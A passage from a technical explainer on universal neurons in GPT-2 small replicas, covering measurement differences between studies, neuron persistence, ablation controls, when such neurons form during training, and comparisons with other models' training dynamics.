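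The falling learning rate could also have caused part of the rise. At a high learning rate, each batch changes the weights more, and this noise may make a neuron less similar to its counterparts. *EvoLM* (2025) found a related effect on performance. It compared language models trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same token counts from a 160-billion-token run. The shorter runs each had a complete learning-rate schedule, and the checkpoints consistently did worse than those models on both general tasks and mathematical reasoning. Likewise, a replica at step 100,000 differs from the model Stanford would have got from a run planned to last 100,000 steps.

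A researcher could test this by continuing training from the 100,000-step checkpoints while quickly lowering the learning rate to zero. If the share of universal neurons jumped to nearly 5.7%, the neurons' roles were probably already in place and lowering the rate had only removed noise. If the share stayed near 4.7%, the extra neurons need more training.

### Why 5.71% and 4.16% don't show a decline

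Nandan and colleagues found that 5.71% of neurons recurred at step 300,000, while Gurnee and colleagues found 4.16% in the finished small replicas. The two teams calculated the share differently, so the gap may not reflect a sharp fall in the last quarter of training, when the learning rate was at its lowest. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the four comparison runs before applying the threshold, while Nandan and colleagues applied it to each run and then averaged the four shares.

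Suppose a neuron has excess correlations of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 with the four runs. Gurnee and colleagues would not count it, because its average is 0.475. It would add half a neuron to Nandan and colleagues' average count, because it passes in two of the four comparisons. A neuron with 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3 has an average of 0.55, so Gurnee and colleagues would count it fully, while Nandan and colleagues would again count it as half a neuron.

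The difference can go either way for a single neuron, but counting pairs separately probably gives a higher total. At step 300,000, about 5.6% of neurons scored between 0.4 and 0.5, and 3.3% scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Because more neurons are just below the 0.5 threshold than just above it, random variation between comparison runs moves more neurons above the threshold than below it.

The groups also used different amounts of text (5 million and 100 million tokens). Applying one method to the same text at steps 300,000 and 400,000 would show whether the share really changed.

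### Do universal neurons stay universal?

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure would be about 6% if a neuron's status at one checkpoint were unrelated to its status at the next. In the last two layers, more than 90% stayed universal, and the share was lower in the middle layers.

That still allows considerable turnover. If exactly 80% of the 1,750 neurons that were universal at step 100,000 stayed universal, 1,400 would remain, and about 650 of the 2,050 universal neurons at step 200,000, nearly a third, would be new.

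However, a neuron can become universal, or stop being universal, without changing much. At step 300,000, 58% of universal neurons had excess correlations between 0.5 and 0.6. If every neuron's excess correlation fell by 0.03, about one in six universal neurons would drop below the threshold, although their activations would still resemble their counterparts' almost as closely as before. A neuron in Alias can also stop being universal without changing at all, if its counterparts in the other runs change.

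Persistence is lower in the middle layers, which is also where Bali and colleagues found that attention heads vary most between runs. One possible reason is that neurons in the middle layers are not directly tied to the vocabulary. Neurons in the first layers work close to the token vectors, and those in the last layers act on the probabilities of particular tokens. Another possible explanation is that universal neurons in the middle layers have scores closer to 0.5, so small changes push more of them below it. The distribution of scores in each layer would help distinguish these explanations.

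The share of neurons that keep their status also can't show whether universal neurons are more stable than others. Few neurons are ever universal, so at least 98% of those that weren't universal at step 100,000 still weren't at step 200,000. All of them could have changed what they respond to between those steps.

A direct test is easy because a neuron keeps its place in the layer throughout a run. A researcher can run the same text through Alias at steps 100,000 and 200,000 and correlate each neuron's activations between the two checkpoints. If universal neurons had higher correlations than other neurons in the same layer, that would be good evidence that universal neurons settle earlier.

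### What happens when universal neurons are removed?

Nandan and colleagues also tested how much the model depends on its universal neurons. They set the activations of groups of neurons to zero, then measured the change in the loss and the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all the tokens and not just the one that comes next:

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

In this usual form, p is a token's probability in the intact model and q is its probability after the removal. KL divergence can reflect changes that don't affect the loss. Suppose the intact model gives three tokens 50%, 30% and 20%, and the altered model gives them 50%, 20% and 30%. If the first token is the right one, the loss is the same for both models, but the KL divergence is 0.04.

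Removing universal neurons changed the predictions more than removing other neurons did, and the effect was by far the largest in the first layer. All the later layers use the first layer's output, so damage there spreads through the whole model. The first feed-forward part of GPT-2 small also helps represent the token itself. McDougall and colleagues treated it as an extension of the embedding in their study of copy suppression. First-layer neurons may therefore matter more because of their position, whether or not they recur in other runs.

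It is less clear what Nandan and colleagues compared the universal neurons with. Their paper states that removing all non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total, changes little. But it also refers to control neurons, and it doesn't give the size of that group. The result means very different things depending on what they removed:

| Neurons removed for comparison | What a small effect would mean |
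|---|---|
| all 34,800 non-universal neurons at once | the model hardly needs most of its feed-forward weights |
| the non-universal neurons of one layer at a time | other layers can make up for the loss |
| a sample as large as the universal group | universal neurons matter more on average |

The claim about the 94% seems unlikely to be literally true. It would mean that one could delete these neurons, which account for about 53 million weights, or 43% of the whole model, with little loss. Many non-universal neurons, especially in the first quarter of the layers, are active on most tokens, so setting them to zero changes the residual stream almost everywhere.

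Removing one layer's neurons at a time could well do little harm. Lad and colleagues deleted whole layers from several model families, including GPT-2, and the models usually kept most of their accuracy unless the deleted layer was near the beginning or the end. If Nandan and colleagues removed one layer's neurons at a time for their comparison, the small effect is better evidence of how layers compensate for each other than of universality.

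An equal-sized sample would be the usual control and is the most plausible reading, but it gives much weaker evidence about the remaining neurons. Suppose that removing a universal neuron does three units of damage, removing any other neuron does one, and the damage adds up. Removing 2,100 universal neurons would then do 6,300 units of damage, and removing 2,100 others would do 2,100. But removing all 34,800 others would do 34,800, more than five times as much as removing the universal ones. In that case, the model would rely mostly on the other neurons even though each universal neuron mattered more individually.

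Two further measurements would settle the matter: the effect of zeroing every non-universal neuron in all 12 layers together, and the effect of removing random groups of them, with the same number from each layer as in the universal group. Repeating the random draw many times would show how unusual the universal group is.

A stricter version would also match the groups on the size of their weights. Universal neurons tend to have large weights, so removing them takes more out of the residual stream when they are active. If removing them still did more damage than removing neurons with equally large weights, then recurrence would help predict a neuron's importance even after accounting for the size of its weights.

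Replacing each activation with its average instead of zero would also help. Most universal neurons are close to zero on most tokens, so the two methods should affect them similarly. But for neurons that are active most of the time, zeroing removes both the information they carry and a constant that later layers have adapted to, while using the average removes only the information.

### When do universal neurons first appear?

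At step 100,000, the share of universal neurons was already 83% of its value at step 300,000, so most of the rise from zero happened before Nandan and colleagues' first measurement. If each step used 512 sequences, the models had processed about 52 billion tokens by then, or nearly six passes over OpenWebText. The universal neurons could have formed in the first thousand steps, or gradually over the whole 100,000.

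The earlier checkpoints could narrow this down. A study could start with about 20 of them, spaced closely early in training and further apart later, and calculate excess correlations among the five runs at each. With 5 million tokens, comparing Alias with the other four runs and their random mixtures takes about 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per checkpoint, or roughly 20 minutes on a GPU that performs 100 trillion a second. Twenty checkpoints would take less than a day, and their weights for all five runs would fill about 26 GB. If the share of recurring neurons rose sharply between two of these checkpoints, the researchers could then test the ones in between.

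The untrained models at step 0 would be a useful check on the baseline. Their neurons may have fairly high correlations by chance, since there are so many candidates and a few common tokens make up much of any text. But before training, individual neurons should correlate no more strongly than random mixtures of neurons do, so the excess correlation should be close to zero unless something is wrong with the baseline.

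Such a study would also need to distinguish when a neuron takes on its final role from when its counterparts in other runs do. Correlating each neuron's activations at earlier steps with its activations at step 400,000 would show when it took on that role. Comparing those times across runs would show whether neurons that end up alike also form at the same time. For example, if a neuron for "an" appeared at step 2,000 in Alias and at step 9,000 in Battlestar, the share of universal neurons would rise only after the neuron had formed in Battlestar.

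Researchers could use the checkpoints to test whether some families of neurons develop before others. Previous-token neurons depend on attention heads that look one token back, so they shouldn't appear before those heads do. Single-token neurons don't need this information and could appear earlier. The weights alone would show when the output of entropy neurons first turns towards the directions that the unembedding ignores.

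### Features over the course of training

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) used the replicas' checkpoints to study how features form, but it looked at sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. It tracked features in the residual stream before layer 5 of Alias and before layer 6 of Arwen, and measured how far they had formed and how their directions changed. The results for the two replicas mostly agreed with those for the paper's other models.

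Features for single tokens existed even before training, because an untrained model already gives every token its own random vector, and the small random weights in the first layers leave much of that vector intact. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for a token even though the model has learned nothing. Some single-token neurons could also exist before training, so a study of when they form has to subtract those already present at step 0.

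The measurements for Alias also contain a glitch that breaks the otherwise consistent pattern. Repeating the analysis on the other four small replicas would show whether the glitch is specific to Alias or occurs in every run of that size. Comparing the glitch with Alias's training log would be especially interesting, given Stanford CRFM's suspicion that some runs had structural flaws.

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) covers much more of the training history than Nandan and colleagues did. It evaluates GPT-2 small, Pythia and two generations of OLMo at 24 different steps from 0 to 400,000. The steps all fit Stanford's schedule, so the GPT-2 checkpoints almost certainly come from a replica. Eight of the steps are in the first 1,000, and the next is step 12,000, skipping 119 available checkpoints from a period when a language model is still changing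 quickly. The paper lists steps 12,000, 15,000 and 20,000 twice each, so some of the repeats may be misprints for steps in the gap.

Attention heads can keep changing late in a run, as those in the Alias replica did when He and colleagues tested indirect-object identification. Apparently no one has published when induction heads or previous-token heads first appear in the replicas.

### Clues from other models

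Studies of other models suggest that important structures form well before step 100,000. Batch sizes differ between models, so tokens are a better basis for comparison than steps. The estimates below for the replicas assume about 524,000 tokens per step.

| Structure and model | When it forms | Equivalent step in a replica |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the previous token, smallest PolyPythias model | begins around 2 billion tokens | 4,000 |
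| Induction heads, models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens | 4,800 to 9,500 |

Stanford saved a checkpoint every 100 steps throughout this range, so the replicas have nearly 50 checkpoints in the induction-head window alone. The exact timing may differ, since the replicas have their own training text and learning rate, and layer scaling slows the later layers' query weights. But the timing estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for these structures to appear as late as step 100,000.

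Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) study a much smaller model in more detail in *Embryology of a Language Model*. It has 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each, with no feed-forward layers. They trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, using four seeds that changed the starting weights and the order of the batches.

For each token in its context, they calculated 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one per head. A susceptibility measures how the token's probability and the model's overall loss vary together under small random changes to a head's weights. It is negative if the changes that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss, in which case the head probably helps predict the token. It is positive if the changes that raise the overall loss tend to make the token more likely, in which case the head probably works against it.

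At step 900, a single direction accounted for 98.8% of the variation between tokens in the 16 numbers, and its share fell to 95.2% by the end of training. The heads' responses to different kinds of token, such as the beginnings and ends of words, changed rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000. The induction circuit formed in two stages, and the second ended at step 17,500, 35% of the way through training. The researchers also found a structure they hadn't known about, which is involved in counting spaces and line breaks.

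The other three seeds developed very similarly. Wang and colleagues judged this largely from two-dimensional maps of the susceptibilities, which can distort distances, but they checked their main observations against the original numbers. The seeds were similar in how their heads respond to broad kinds of token, which doesn't mean that individual heads match. The model has no feed-forward neurons, so it can't show whether universal neurons also develop on a common timetable.
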